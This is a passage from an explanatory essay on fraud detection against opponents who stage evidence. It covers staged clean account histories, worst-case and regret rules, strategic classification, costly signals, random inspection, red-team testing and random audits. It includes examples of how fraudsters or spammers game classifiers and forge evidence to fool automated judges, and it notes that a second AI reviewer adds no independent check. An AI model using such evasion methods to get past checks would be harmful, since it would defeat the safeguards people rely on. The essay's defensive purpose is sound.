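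Choosing by the worst case also requires deciding whether to choose request by request or set one rule in advance. Suppose the experts say that at most 20% of fraudsters stage. An officer who considers one request at a time would see from the table that the worst-case average is $2,343 per request for holding and $1,740 for calling, and would call. A manager who sets one rule for all 100,000 accounts would compare a total of $267,300 for holding with up to $355,000 for calling, and would hold. They disagree because the number of large requests rises from 114 if nobody stages to 204 if 20% of fraudsters do, and the officer's per-request averages don't account for this increase.

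*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) studies this conflict and treats the manager's approach as the benchmark. In its example, an official must approve or reject a policy after a trial on a different population. The official is sure that the policy's effect averages out to zero. But choosing by the worst case after seeing the trial means assuming a large harm if the result is bad and only a small benefit if it is good, and no single prior in the official's set implies both. Lim concludes that choosing case by case is justified only when the uncertainty concerns things the data cannot distinguish and no further assumption links the cases the data can distinguish. The bank doesn't meet that condition, because the number of large requests is evidence about staging, so it should set its rule in advance.

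Even then, the range alone does not determine the decision. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) points out that robust criteria can disagree about the same set of priors. One alternative is to minimise the maximum *regret*, the extra cost compared with the action that would have been best. With a limit of 20%, the maximum regret is about $187,000 for holding, which occurs if nobody stages, and $88,000 for calling. Minimising regret therefore favours calling, whereas minimising cost favours holding. An operator who has to keep losses within a budget has a reason to use cost, while one who must answer for needless inconvenience to customers may prefer regret.

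### Working out what the opponent would do

Worst-case methods use no information about the people behind the share. But fraudsters usually want money, and the bank knows something about what they can gain and what preparation costs them. *Adversarial risk analysis* uses this knowledge. The analyst puts a probability distribution on everything uncertain about the opponent's decision problem, then solves it to forecast what the opponent will do.

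Suppose a clean year costs a fraudster between $1,000 and $5,000 in fees, time and forgone thefts, and adds $5,000 to the takings if the final transfer goes through. The bank does not know the exact cost or how likely the fraudster thinks success is, so it treats all costs in that range as equally likely, and does the same for all probabilities of success from 0 to 1. It then simulates many fraudsters and counts those who expect to profit from a clean year. A fraudster who faces a cost of $2,000 will prepare only if success seems more than 40% likely. Of all the simulated fraudsters, 40% prepare.

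The forecast is more useful than a range because it responds to the bank's own rule. Suppose the bank begins to hold large transfers, and fraudsters learn of this and now put their chance of success between 0 and 0.5. The same simulation then gives 11% as the share of fraudsters who stage. At that share, calling would cost about $235,000, less than the $267,300 for holding. The bank should still keep holding, because if it switched to calling, the share would return to 40% once fraudsters noticed, and calling would then cost about $630,000.

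Game-theoretic learning builds this reaction into training. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues have the classifier move first and the adversary respond. If several responses suit the adversary equally well, they assume it picks the one that is worst for the classifier. They give the adversary its own objective because a fraudster's profit is not simply the reverse of a filter's accuracy. On spam and fake reviews, their method predicted later data better than an earlier model of the same kind. It also matters whether the opponent can see the rule. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and argues that this suits attackers who cannot fully observe the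 defence.

Banks and colleagues object that such games usually assume both sides know each other's beliefs, which opponents have good reason to hide. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption, but the analyst still has to guess how the opponent reasons, a problem they call *concept uncertainty*. A fraudster might ignore the bank's rule, might wait a year because the bank trusts old accounts, or might request smaller transfers because he expects the bank to hold large ones. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep. That finding may not help a bank much, since fraudsters can also learn what works by trial and error.

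Naveiro and colleagues tested adversarial risk analysis on 4,601 emails, with a simulated spammer who could add one word to each message. Their filter was right more than 90% of the time and beat a standard filter, even when that filter was given only unaltered messages. Part of the gain came from assuming, correctly, that the spammer would alter nearly every message, so an email that looked like unaltered spam was probably legitimate.

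They then made the spammer's beliefs differ from what the filter assumed. Accuracy stayed above 87%, and the filter generally performed better than a game-theoretic version that treated the spammer's beliefs as known. When the spammer behaved almost exactly as expected, allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter worse. This is encouraging evidence that the filter can tolerate wrong numbers, but the simulated spammer always followed the decision model built into the filter, so the tests give little evidence of how the filter would perform if that model were wrong.

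Cases with many features also take a lot of computing. If a spammer can add or remove any of 54 words, a message has about 18 million billion possible versions. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) shows why the effort may be worthwhile. A malware classifier that ignored attackers was right 69% of the time on untouched files, 53% when the attacker could change one feature and 42% when it could change four. The paper's remedy is to simulate original cases, let a simulated attacker alter the malicious ones, and keep the cases that end up looking like the one at hand. The kept cases show what the original probably was.

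The second and third answers work best together. Ehrenberg and colleagues define a set of plausible incentives and defend against the worst opponent within it. Their classifier trained against all attacks was right 45.5% of the time when the attacker benefited from any mistake, but 69.9% on average when the attacker wanted one particular mistake for each kind of picture. Training only against attackers with plausible incentives generally gave better protection from them and kept more accuracy on unaltered pictures. The bank could use fraudsters' costs and gains to rule out some shares, then choose the rule that does best in the worst remaining case. It would still be wrong about an opponent who wants something other than money.

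### Suspicion that nothing can refute

An aid that allows for staging can use it to explain away any evidence. E. T. Jaynes discusses a similar problem in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. In a reported telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance would give about 7,420. That practically rules out chance, but Jaynes was not persuaded that she was telepathic, because trickery or error would explain the score just as well.

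Suppose a reader gives telepathy a prior of one in a billion and deception one in a thousand. If both explain the score equally well, deception remains a million times more likely than telepathy, and a higher score would not change that. This reasoning is correct, but the reader would never believe Stewart even if the telepathy were real. The Belgian officials who dismissed the genuine German invasion plans were in much the same position. Jaynes's colleagues doubted the large improvement he reported in a method of signal analysis until he gave out free programs that let them test it on data they chose.

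A bank that makes an arithmetic mistake can do worse than this reader. Suppose 10% of an honest customer's months contain something odd. An analyst suspects a mastermind, and decides that a mastermind would produce clean months and that an odd month is a double bluff. If the analyst mistakenly treats each as certain under that hypothesis, a clean month multiplies the odds by 1.11 and an odd one by 10. Five clean years raise a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 to 36%, and nothing the customer does can lower it.

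The error is ignoring that the probabilities of a clean month and an odd month must add up to 1. If staged accounts are clean in 95% of months, they must be odd in 5%. A clean month then multiplies the odds of staging by 1.06, and an odd month halves them, although it may raise the suspicion of ordinary fraud. If the analyst instead assumes that staged accounts copy honest ones perfectly, the bank needs evidence other than the monthly record.

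A prior range of 0% to 100% also prevents learning because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it remains 0% to 100% after any evidence that both hypotheses allow. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Suppose instead that the bank puts the probability that an account is staged between 1% and 50%, and then sees evidence that an honest customer is 20 times as likely to produce as a staged account. The range falls to between 0.05% and 4.8%.

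More caution is not always safer. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) describes robustness and learning as partly opposed. In one example, a strong constraint on the probability of the data makes the method robust but unable to learn, and relaxing the constraint allows learning but makes the answers fragile.

A bank that dismissed every suspicion it couldn't test decisively would be easy to rob. Keeley (1999), a philosopher who writes about conspiracy theories, argues against rejecting every hypothesis that is hard to refute. Demanding that a theory be refutable makes sense in natural science, where the thing under study has no interest in the result, but it makes less sense when powerful people are trying to mislead the investigation, as Richard Nixon did.

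The mistake is changing the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. A post on the Blog of the APA, *the warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (2020), describes how believers rescue a theory by adding conspirators or making them cleverer. The bank can allow such changes if it sets their probability before seeing the evidence. Suppose a branch manager vouches for the customer. Managers vouch for 95% of honest customers and are fooled into vouching for 10% of those who stage. The analyst objects that the customer may have bribed the manager. If bribery occurs in 1% of staged cases, the chance that the manager vouches for a customer who stages rises only from 10% to 10.9%. The manager's word still divides the odds of staging by almost nine.

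Predictions also need a deadline. Suppose the bank writes down that half of the remaining staged accounts will request a large transfer each quarter. Each quarter without a request then roughly halves the odds of staging, so after a year they are about a sixteenth of their starting value. An analyst who keeps postponing the predicted date of the theft will never lower the odds. The bank should count only quarters in which the account could have obtained a sum worth taking, because a patient fraudster may pass up smaller sums.

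The bank can test the guessed share in the same way. If 40% of fraudsters stage, it should receive about 294 large requests from clean accounts, or about 114 if none do. A count of 120 would be strong evidence against the 40%, unless fraudsters request large transfers less often than the bank assumed, so it has to record the rate it assumes for those requests before it counts.

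## Choosing evidence and decision rules that are costly to fake

The share of fraudsters who stage a clean year depends partly on what the bank rewards, so the bank can lower it by relying on evidence that is too expensive for fraudsters to fake. Its staging-adjusted probability of fraud then depends less on a guess about that share.

### When a signal separates honest people from fraudsters

A signal separates honest parties from hostile ones only if hostile parties would lose more by faking it than they would gain from the deception, and honest parties still find it worth sending. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a signal that fails this test. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

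Suppose an online marketplace wants to keep out sellers who take payment and never deliver. A fraudulent seller can take $8,000 before the marketplace closes the account, and an honest seller makes $3,000 a year. (These figures are invented, and the deposits cost an honest seller 5% in lost interest.)

| What the marketplace requires | Honest seller's profit | Fraudulent seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
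| Nothing | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Fifty good reviews, which a fraudster can buy for $500 | $3,000 | $7,500 |
| A fee of $8,500 | −$5,500 | −$500 |
| A $5,000 deposit, which fraudulent sellers forfeit | $2,750 | $3,000 |
| A $10,000 deposit, which fraudulent sellers forfeit | $2,500 | −$2,000 |

The fee stops fraud but also drives out honest sellers, because it costs honest and fraudulent sellers the same. Only the larger deposit separates the two groups. It works because the marketplace finds out within the year who failed to deliver, so it would be useless against fraud that nobody reports. It would also fail against a seller who could take $25,000.

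The clean year in the bank example is a weak signal by this standard, because staging it never cost a fraudster more than it could add to the amount stolen.

Similar kinds of behaviour can differ a lot in how hard they are to change. In the Kenyan phone experiment, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* found that people could change their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones. Simple measures, such as the average length of calls, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much that length varied. The paper's method gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to change, instead of dropping every input that people can influence. An input that people will manipulate can even be useful if the people the designer wants to accept can manipulate it more easily than others can.

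### Independent channels

According to R. V. Jones's rule, extra channels of information make deception harder. One reason is that the costs of faking them add up. If a fake trade reference and a fake warehouse cost $5,000 each, a fraudulent seller with $8,000 to gain could profit from faking one but would lose money by faking both.

The second half of the rule is that, within limits, a deception becomes more convincing as the deceiver controls more of the channels. Suppose 2% of requests to pay a supplier into a new bank account are fraudulent. A company that receives such a request asks for confirmation by email and by phone. Genuine requests pass each check 95% of the time, and fraudulent ones 20% of the time.

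If the checks are independent, passing both divides the odds of fraud by about 23 and leaves a 0.09% probability of fraud. But suppose the company takes the phone number from the supplier's email. A fraudster who has broken into the email account can change the number and answer the call, so the second check adds nothing. Passing both checks then divides the odds by only 4.75 and leaves a 0.43% probability of fraud.

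The company can test whether two channels are separate by asking what the fraudster would have to do to control both. If the company called a number it already had on file, the fraudster would have to take over the supplier's phone as well. Having a second AI model read the same email would not make the fraud any harder. The vending machine's second agent had the same weakness.

More checks also stop more genuine requests. If each check wrongly stops 5% of them, two independent checks stop almost 10% and five stop about 23%. A few checks that are hard to fake are therefore better than many weak ones.

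### Provoking a reaction

An opponent has time to prepare the evidence a defender routinely looks at. *Active probing* means acting to provoke a reaction the opponent has not prepared.

On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin was in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine. Ukrainian troops were due to occupy a trench at Kotlyne the next day, but the command post's staff did not know whether the Russians had already taken it. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people leaving a bunker with a third, who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner. They began to search the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it.

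Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 50% chance before the call that Russians held the trench. If they did, there was a 60% chance they would come out and search. If Ukrainians held it, there was a 5% chance they would do something that looked the same. Seeing the search raises the probability that Russians held the trench to 92%. Seeing no search would have lowered it only to 30%, since Russian soldiers might have stayed in the bunker.

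The soldiers had little time to think and no obvious reason to suspect a test. That advantage would probably fade with use. Maurin says the Ukrainians later used the same trick to pretend to hold ground while they evacuated survivors elsewhere. A Russian commander who noticed this might have started to ignore such calls or to stage a response. The story also describes a single success and is told by someone who took part.

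A bank can probe for fraud without lying. It might tell a customer that a large transfer will take two working days. Most honest customers can wait, but a thief using a hijacked account may cancel the transfer or try to split it, because the real owner could notice at any moment. The delay would not bother a patient fraudster who opened the account, so the bank would need a different probe, such as asking for an invoice and then calling the business that supposedly issued it.

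### Setting a rule with the response in mind

People will adapt to a decision rule however good its evidence is. In the game Dalvi and colleagues describe, a spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get a message past a filter, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. The filter's designer predicts what the spammer will do and adjusts the filter accordingly.

In one test, a spammer gained 20 units for a delivered message and lost 1 for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages, and all 481 when the spammer added words. A filter adjusted for this tactic missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164. These results are the best case for the adjusted filter, because its designer knew exactly which changes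 the spammer could make and how much each would reduce the spammer's gain.

As the game was repeated, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels. Once the spammer had used a set of innocent-looking words, the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped them, and after a round in which no spam contained them, they looked innocent again.

Hardt and colleagues have the designer publish the rule first, knowing that everyone will respond to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that children from homes with at least 100 books do well at a school and other children do not. A book costs $5 and a place is worth $1,000 to any family, so a family gains by buying books only if it needs fewer than 200. If the school requires 100 books, even a family with none can qualify by spending $500. If it requires 299, a family with 100 can buy the other 199 for $995,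 but a family with 99 would have to spend $1,000 and would gain nothing. The higher threshold therefore admits exactly the children the school wanted.

This works only if every family faces about the same costs. A family that can get second-hand books for $2.50 could start with none and buy enough to get in for $747.50. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites theoretical work showing that such differences in cost make people's behaviour less informative about them.

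A defender may not need to know precisely how hard each signal is to fake, however. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed, for example, that spammers lose revenue when they remove a web link but can easily change the length of a post. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and these assumptions were partly wrong. The researchers simulated the gaming, so the test does not show how real spammers would have reacted.

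The designer also has to guess what opponents want. In an example from Ehrenberg and colleagues, someone who alters road signs to disrupt traffic would rather make a speed limit sign look like a stop sign than like another speed limit sign. In their image tests, training a classifier against the opponent's actual aim improved accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points on average over training it against every possible attack. But a classifier trained for the wrong aim could do worse than one trained against every attack.

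### Rules that gaming makes impossible

Moving the threshold is enough for a linear rule, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights and compares the total with that threshold. Many fraud models are non-linear. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that some distinctions such a model could normally make become impossible once people respond to it.

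Suppose a bank wants to accept customers who spend between $480 and $520 a month, and anyone can easily raise or lower their spending by up to $100. If the bank accepts even one amount, such as $500, everyone who normally spends between $400 and $600 can match it. So no rule based on spending can accept only the people who started between $480 and $520, however flexible the model is.

In the worst cases that Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct, a model could classify everyone correctly if nobody gamed it, but with gaming no rule does better than giving everyone the more common label. In their simulations on less extreme data, the best possible non-linear rule still did much better than a linear one on difficult problems. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, have since developed a way to train non-linear models that accounts for gaming, and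 it improved accuracy on common datasets. But if gaming has made a distinction impossible, better training cannot recover it, and the bank would need another input that is harder to change.

### Inspecting at random

An opponent who can predict which cases a defender will check can use the others. Suppose a defender has one guard for two warehouses, each holding $100,000 of goods, and an attacker can raid one of them. If the attacker knows where the guard will be, it raids the other warehouse and the defender loses $100,000. If the defender tosses a coin each night to decide where to post the guard, the attacker meets the guard half the time whichever warehouse it raids, and the defender's loss falls to $50,000 per raid on average.

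No mix does better than an even split. If the guard is at the first warehouse with probability p, a raid succeeds there with probability 1 − p and at the second with probability p. An attacker who knows p will raid the warehouse with the higher chance of success, and that chance is always at least one half.

An even mix is best only because the warehouses are equally valuable. If one holds $300,000 and the other $100,000, the guard should be at the richer one three nights in four. The expected loss is then $75,000 wherever the attacker goes. It could reach $100,000 if the guard always stayed at the richer warehouse, and $150,000 if the guard chose by coin toss.

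Random inspection also imposes an expected cost that smugglers cannot remove by staging. Suppose a smuggler gains $50,000 if a load gets through the port and loses $200,000 if officers find it. Smuggling stops being profitable once officers open more than 20% of containers at random. If the gain were $2 million and the penalty the same, they would have to open more than about 91%. The port can reasonably inspect shippers with good records less often, but the rate should depend on what a smuggler could gain from the load, and it should never fall to zero.

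### Switching between rules

A defender can also choose at random between two scoring rules. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule from data, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can learn the rule too. Switching between two rules limits how well the attacker can do this. If the rules disagree on a share Δ of cases and the defender uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's best copy will be wrong in this share of cases:

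Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

Suppose the two rules are wrong in 3% and 5% of cases and disagree on 6%. With an even mix, the defender's error rate rises from 3% to 4%, and the attacker's copy is wrong 3% of the time. Both the defender's added error and the attacker's error grow linearly as the defender moves from using only the better rule to an even mix, so in the basic model the best policy is one of those two extremes. Vorobeychik and Li find that an even mix is best when attacks are highly targeted, while the better rule alone is usually best when they are indiscriminate.

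Mixing helps only if the rules differ enough. In tests with pairs of spam filters that used different features, the benefit faded as the filters learned from more data, probably because accurate filters make similar decisions.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows that choosing at random between two decision rules can discourage gaming, even if the defender publishes both rules and the odds. Suppose acceptance is worth $100 and satisfying either rule costs $60. With one fixed rule, gaming earns a profit of $40. With an even mix, $60 buys only a half chance of acceptance, worth $50, and satisfying both rules costs $120, so people stop gaming. If each rule cost only $40 to satisfy, people would satisfy both and the mix would not deter them. If each cost more than $100, nobody would game even a single rule.

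The same pattern appeared in tests that simulated gaming on three datasets. A mix of two decision trees was more accurate than the best single tree by up to 13 percentage points on card fraud data, 8 on consumer credit data and 15 on housing data, depending on the cost of gaming. Using more than two trees added little.

Choosing among rules at random can give two identical customers different answers, which many people would consider unfair. It can also reject an honest customer whom another of the rules would have accepted. Geary and Gouk add that someone may need to audit the draws, since the deterrent works only if people believe they are random.

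### Secrecy and openness

Many organisations keep their rule secret instead. Hardt and colleagues object that a rule can leak and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Geary and Gouk measured how quickly outsiders might do so. On the card fraud data, a secret fixed rule did at least as well as the published mix while opponents had seen few decisions. Once opponents had pooled reports of about 100 decisions, the secret rule did worse, even though 5% of the reports were wrong. These simulated opponents started with a list of possible rules, so real ones might need longer. But a gang that tests a bank with many accounts could probably collect 100 decisions fairly easily.

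Secrecy also matters less when the rule is well designed. In the Kenyan experiment, telling people how the rule worked reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for models that took the cost of manipulation into account. Disclosing the rule can even help its designer, because it is easier to predict how people will respond to a rule they know.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies partial disclosure. In its example, a firm announces that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Applicants who are good at only one have to prepare for the other as well, and if that is too much work, those already good at both have an advantage. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that an intermediate amount of ambiguity gives the best results. In their model, people are cautious and make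 an effort only if it guarantees acceptance under every possible rule. A fraudster with hundreds of accounts can gamble, so partial disclosure may deter honest applicants more than organised criminals.

A bank could reasonably tell customers what kinds of evidence it uses while keeping exact thresholds and the timing of random checks private. It should still estimate what it would lose if the thresholds leaked, because secrecy may only delay that loss.

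### What honest people pay

Rules that make deception harder often burden honest people too. Researchers measure this as *social burden*, the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to be accepted. Suppose four deserving families own 100, 200, 300 and 400 books, and the school requires 299. At $5 a book, the first family has to spend $995, the second $495, and the other two nothing, an average of $372.50. The school's decisions are all correct, but two families have bought books they did not want.

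The burden often falls on people who have done nothing suspicious. If each quiet month costs a fraudster $300 and the bank's trust is worth $5,000, the bank can make waiting unprofitable by requiring 17 quiet months. Every honest new customer has to wait 17 months too. In the marketplace, the $10,000 deposit shuts out honest sellers who cannot raise the money. Geary and Gouk cite earlier research showing that cautious rules often reject deserving people who are least able to adapt to them.

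An operator that counts only its own costs will overlook what its checks cost honest people. Suppose a bank with 99,000 honest customers and 1,000 fraudsters asks everyone for extra documents. The check costs the bank $2 per customer, takes $10 worth of each honest customer's time and prevents 300 frauds of $3,000 each. The bank spends $200,000 to save $900,000, a net gain of $700,000. But honest customers lose $990,000 worth of time, so the bank and its honest customers together are $290,000 worse off.

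The bank can reduce this burden by asking for proof only when a customer wants something a fraudster would find valuable. In the earlier example where 40% of fraudsters stage a clean year, 89 honest customers with clean accounts and 205 fraudsters requested a large transfer. Asking only these customers for documents would take $890 worth of the honest customers' time.

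## Testing and monitoring the aid in use

A bank that has chosen its evidence and rules carefully still has to find out whether they work against people who prepare for them. Accuracy on past data cannot show this. If the example bank's aid misses all 400 fraudsters who stage a clean year and classifies everyone else correctly, it is correct on 99.6% of the 100,000 accounts. If the bank's records still label those fraudsters honest, the aid's measured accuracy is 100%.

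Past data also contains only methods that opponents have already used. In simulations of computer attacks, Canale's complete detection system kept 57% to 61% of attacks in the analysts' queue, but it detected only 17% of attacks of types not used to tune it.

### A red team with time to prepare

A *red team* attacks a system on its owner's behalf. To test for staging, it needs technical skill, a budget and several months. It should know only what an opponent could find out, and it should build whole histories from transactions it could actually carry out. *FraudBench* points out that searching only among possible attacks is a different test from inventing attacks freely and discarding the impossible ones afterwards.

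The team can open test accounts and let them age, or it can insert invented histories into a copy of the bank's data. Using a copy is quicker, but it cannot show whether staff would have noticed something during the year.

The most useful score is the least effort an opponent needs to mislead the aid by staging events. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) takes a similar approach to programs that judge whether evidence confirms a security flaw. It measures how much of the evidence an attacker must write before a program wrongly confirms the flaw, counting only cases the program judged correctly before the attack. It also searches for the shortest version of each successful forgery. A red team that succeeds with twelve months of staged quiet can likewise try six, then three.

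Suppose a team with $60,000 tests two aids that approve transfers. (The figures are invented.)

| Size of transfer | Cheapest staging that fooled aid A | Cheapest staging that fooled aid B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $900 | $200 |
| $10,000 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| $50,000 | $2,000 | None found |

Aid A was right in 99.4% of past cases and aid B in 99.1%. But a fraudster can spend $2,000 to take $50,000 from a bank that uses A, while the most profitable attack on a bank that uses B earns $4,000. B is the better choice unless small frauds are very common.

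A successful attack that costs $2,000 proves that the minimum cost of beating the aid is no higher than that. If the team finds no successful attack, a criminal with a better idea may still find one. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) shows how to put a confidence limit on the results of a stress test, but the limit covers only the kinds of variation that the tester declared in advance. The team should also look for the cheapest way to make the aid block an innocent customer or overwhelm its reviewers.

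### Auditing cases that the aid passed

A red team can show that staging is possible, but not how common it is. To estimate that, the bank has to investigate cases the aid passed. Many organisations check only flagged cases, a habit that *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) criticises in audits of AI-written labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no number of such checks can put an upper limit on how much an aid has missed. Even if every passed case were fraudulent, the flagged cases would look the same.

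Suppose the bank picks 300 passed accounts at random, investigates them and finds no fraud. If a share p of passed accounts were fraudulent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At 1% that chance is 4.9%. Setting it to exactly 5% gives the upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If no events occur in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n.

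With a limit of 1%, the aid could still miss nearly all of the bank's 1,000 fraudsters. If it passed 98,000 of the bank's 100,000 accounts, up to about 970 of them could be fraudulent. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits with no fraud found.

The limit also applies only to cases like those audited, so a clean result in March is weak evidence about a gang that arrives in June. If just 15 of the 300 accounts had requested a large transfer, the limit for such accounts would be 18%, so the bank should sample large requests separately and more heavily.

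The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every fraud. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. The IRS audits a random sample of US tax returns and adjusts for what its examiners probably missed. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment raised the estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

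Staged accounts are especially likely to pass an audit, so auditors need evidence that would have been hard for the owner to prepare, such as records held by someone else. The bank should also keep monitoring the audited accounts until their owners have had a chance to take a large sum.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs large random audits. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) describes reviews of 13,043 benefit claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, in which staff interview claimants and check their evidence. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) uses mostly these reviews to estimate that the department overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its spending. The estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in a year, but this could be due to chance even with 3,998 claims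 in the sample.

The reviews can miss fraud and can also record it where there was none. They miss most claims that last only a few weeks, and they do not cover advance payments. DWP assumes fraud when claimants fail to send evidence and it ends their claims. It has begun to withdraw that assumption when people claim again and supply the evidence. This change cut one year's estimate of Universal Credit fraud by £130 million.

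A random sample can also serve as a comparison for a model. The UK National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found its model for advance payments about three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. This is good evidence that the model does better than chance, but it doesn't show what share of the fraud the model misses.

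Random checks can continue while the aid is in use. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, send every decision below a confidence threshold to an auditor, along with a random share γ of the rest. If γ is 2%, each mistake that auditors find among the confident decisions counts as 50. The method moves the threshold after each such discovery to keep the share of mistakes that escape audit near a chosen target. The gap between the true share and the target is at most

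(1/η + 1/γ) / n

Here η sets how far the threshold moves after a mistake, and n is the expected number of mistakes. The guarantee holds even if opponents adapt to past audits, since they cannot predict the next random check. But with η at 0.1 and γ at 2%, the gap could be 1 percentage point after 6,000 mistakes and 60 points after 100. The guarantee is weak where mistakes are rare, and it also assumes auditors are always right.

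### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Between audits, operators can watch for signs of staging in live data. Each sign also has an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | How an opponent could cause it | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories that are too regular | Generating the activity with software | Salaries, rent and other automatic payments | Whether irregular spending, such as repairs, is missing |
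| Alarms fall but losses do not | Learning what the aid accepts | Victims report late, so the losses belong to earlier months | Losses by date of payment |
| A burst of harmless alarms | Conditioning or decoys | A software update, a faulty sensor or a holiday | Whether a few parties cause most of them |
| Behaviour shifts soon after a rule changes | Finding the new threshold | Honest people adapt too | Whether people still under the old rule behave the same way |

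Software can easily produce simulated people who are too similar. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone is identical. It was 0.05 in Canale's default simulation, compared with 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data. But Canale could make the simulated people more varied, and a fraudster could do the same.

The bank can test whether a rule change caused a shift by introducing the rule for a random half of its customers. If payments bunch just below the new limit only in that half, the rule caused the bunching, although the customers responsible may be honest. Between 2021 and 2025, DWP rejected a sharply rising share of applications for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners. It attributes the rise to financial pressure during the pandemic, a government campaign, journalists who encouraged people to apply, and a change in who could receive winter fuel payments.

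Watching for many signs produces many false alarms. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean sessions, together sent 47% of those sessions to review. An operator should set one limit on the detectors' combined false-alarm rate.

### Retraining on data that opponents may have staged

Retraining can make a model treat staged histories as genuine, as happened when the example bank labelled its patient fraudsters honest. The bank can leave an account unlabelled until its owner has had a chance to take a worthwhile sum. It can also hold back a set of cases whose outcomes it has confirmed through evidence the customer did not control, and never train on them. Random audits are a good source of these cases because they select cases independently of the aid's decisions. The set needs regular additions because older cases reflect how earlier opponents behaved.

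Before each release, the bank should run the old and new models on the trusted cases and on the red team's histories. If the new model gives quiet accounts a lower risk score than the old one did, but audits have not found those accounts any safer, the training data may include staged behavior.

Each trusted case should serve only one purpose. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses one group of labels to correct the base rate, another to set thresholds and a third to evaluate the result. A bank with 900 audited cases could put 300 in each group. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that developers who have used test results to improve a system need fresh cases to certify the new version. A red team's old attacks likewise become less informative as developers learn to stop them.

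Srivastava and Paul set their alarm thresholds using only clean sessions, not the test attacks. This keeps the test fair, but staged sessions among the supposedly clean ones could still distort the thresholds.

Every retrained version of the aid needs its own test, because more training can help or harm. Training with rewards made Canale's small model wrongly close more alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Giving it a second pass through labelled examples instead cut the share of these alerts it wrongly closed from 36% to 13%.

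### What the aid should show its user

A single probability hides the assumptions an opponent may have manipulated. For a large transfer from an account with a clean year, the example bank's aid could show:

- **Base rate:** The 70% probability of fraud assumes that 1% of accounts are fraudulent and that 40% of fraudsters stage a clean year. The 40% is a guess.
- **Who could have influenced it:** The customer controls the account history.
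- **If the guess is wrong:** The probability is 22% if no fraudster stages and 84% if all do. Holding the payment is cheaper than calling the customer if more than about 14% stage.

A longer explanation is not necessarily safer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, but reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. The screen should therefore offer a quick check, such as calling a phone number the bank already had on file.

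### Over-reliance on automated advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

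Those ten correct suggestions built trust before the errors came, as a fraudster's good record does before the fraud. The researchers chose the error rate and simulated the AI, so the size of the fall may not carry over to a real clinic. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell significantly below its usual level when the AI was wrong.

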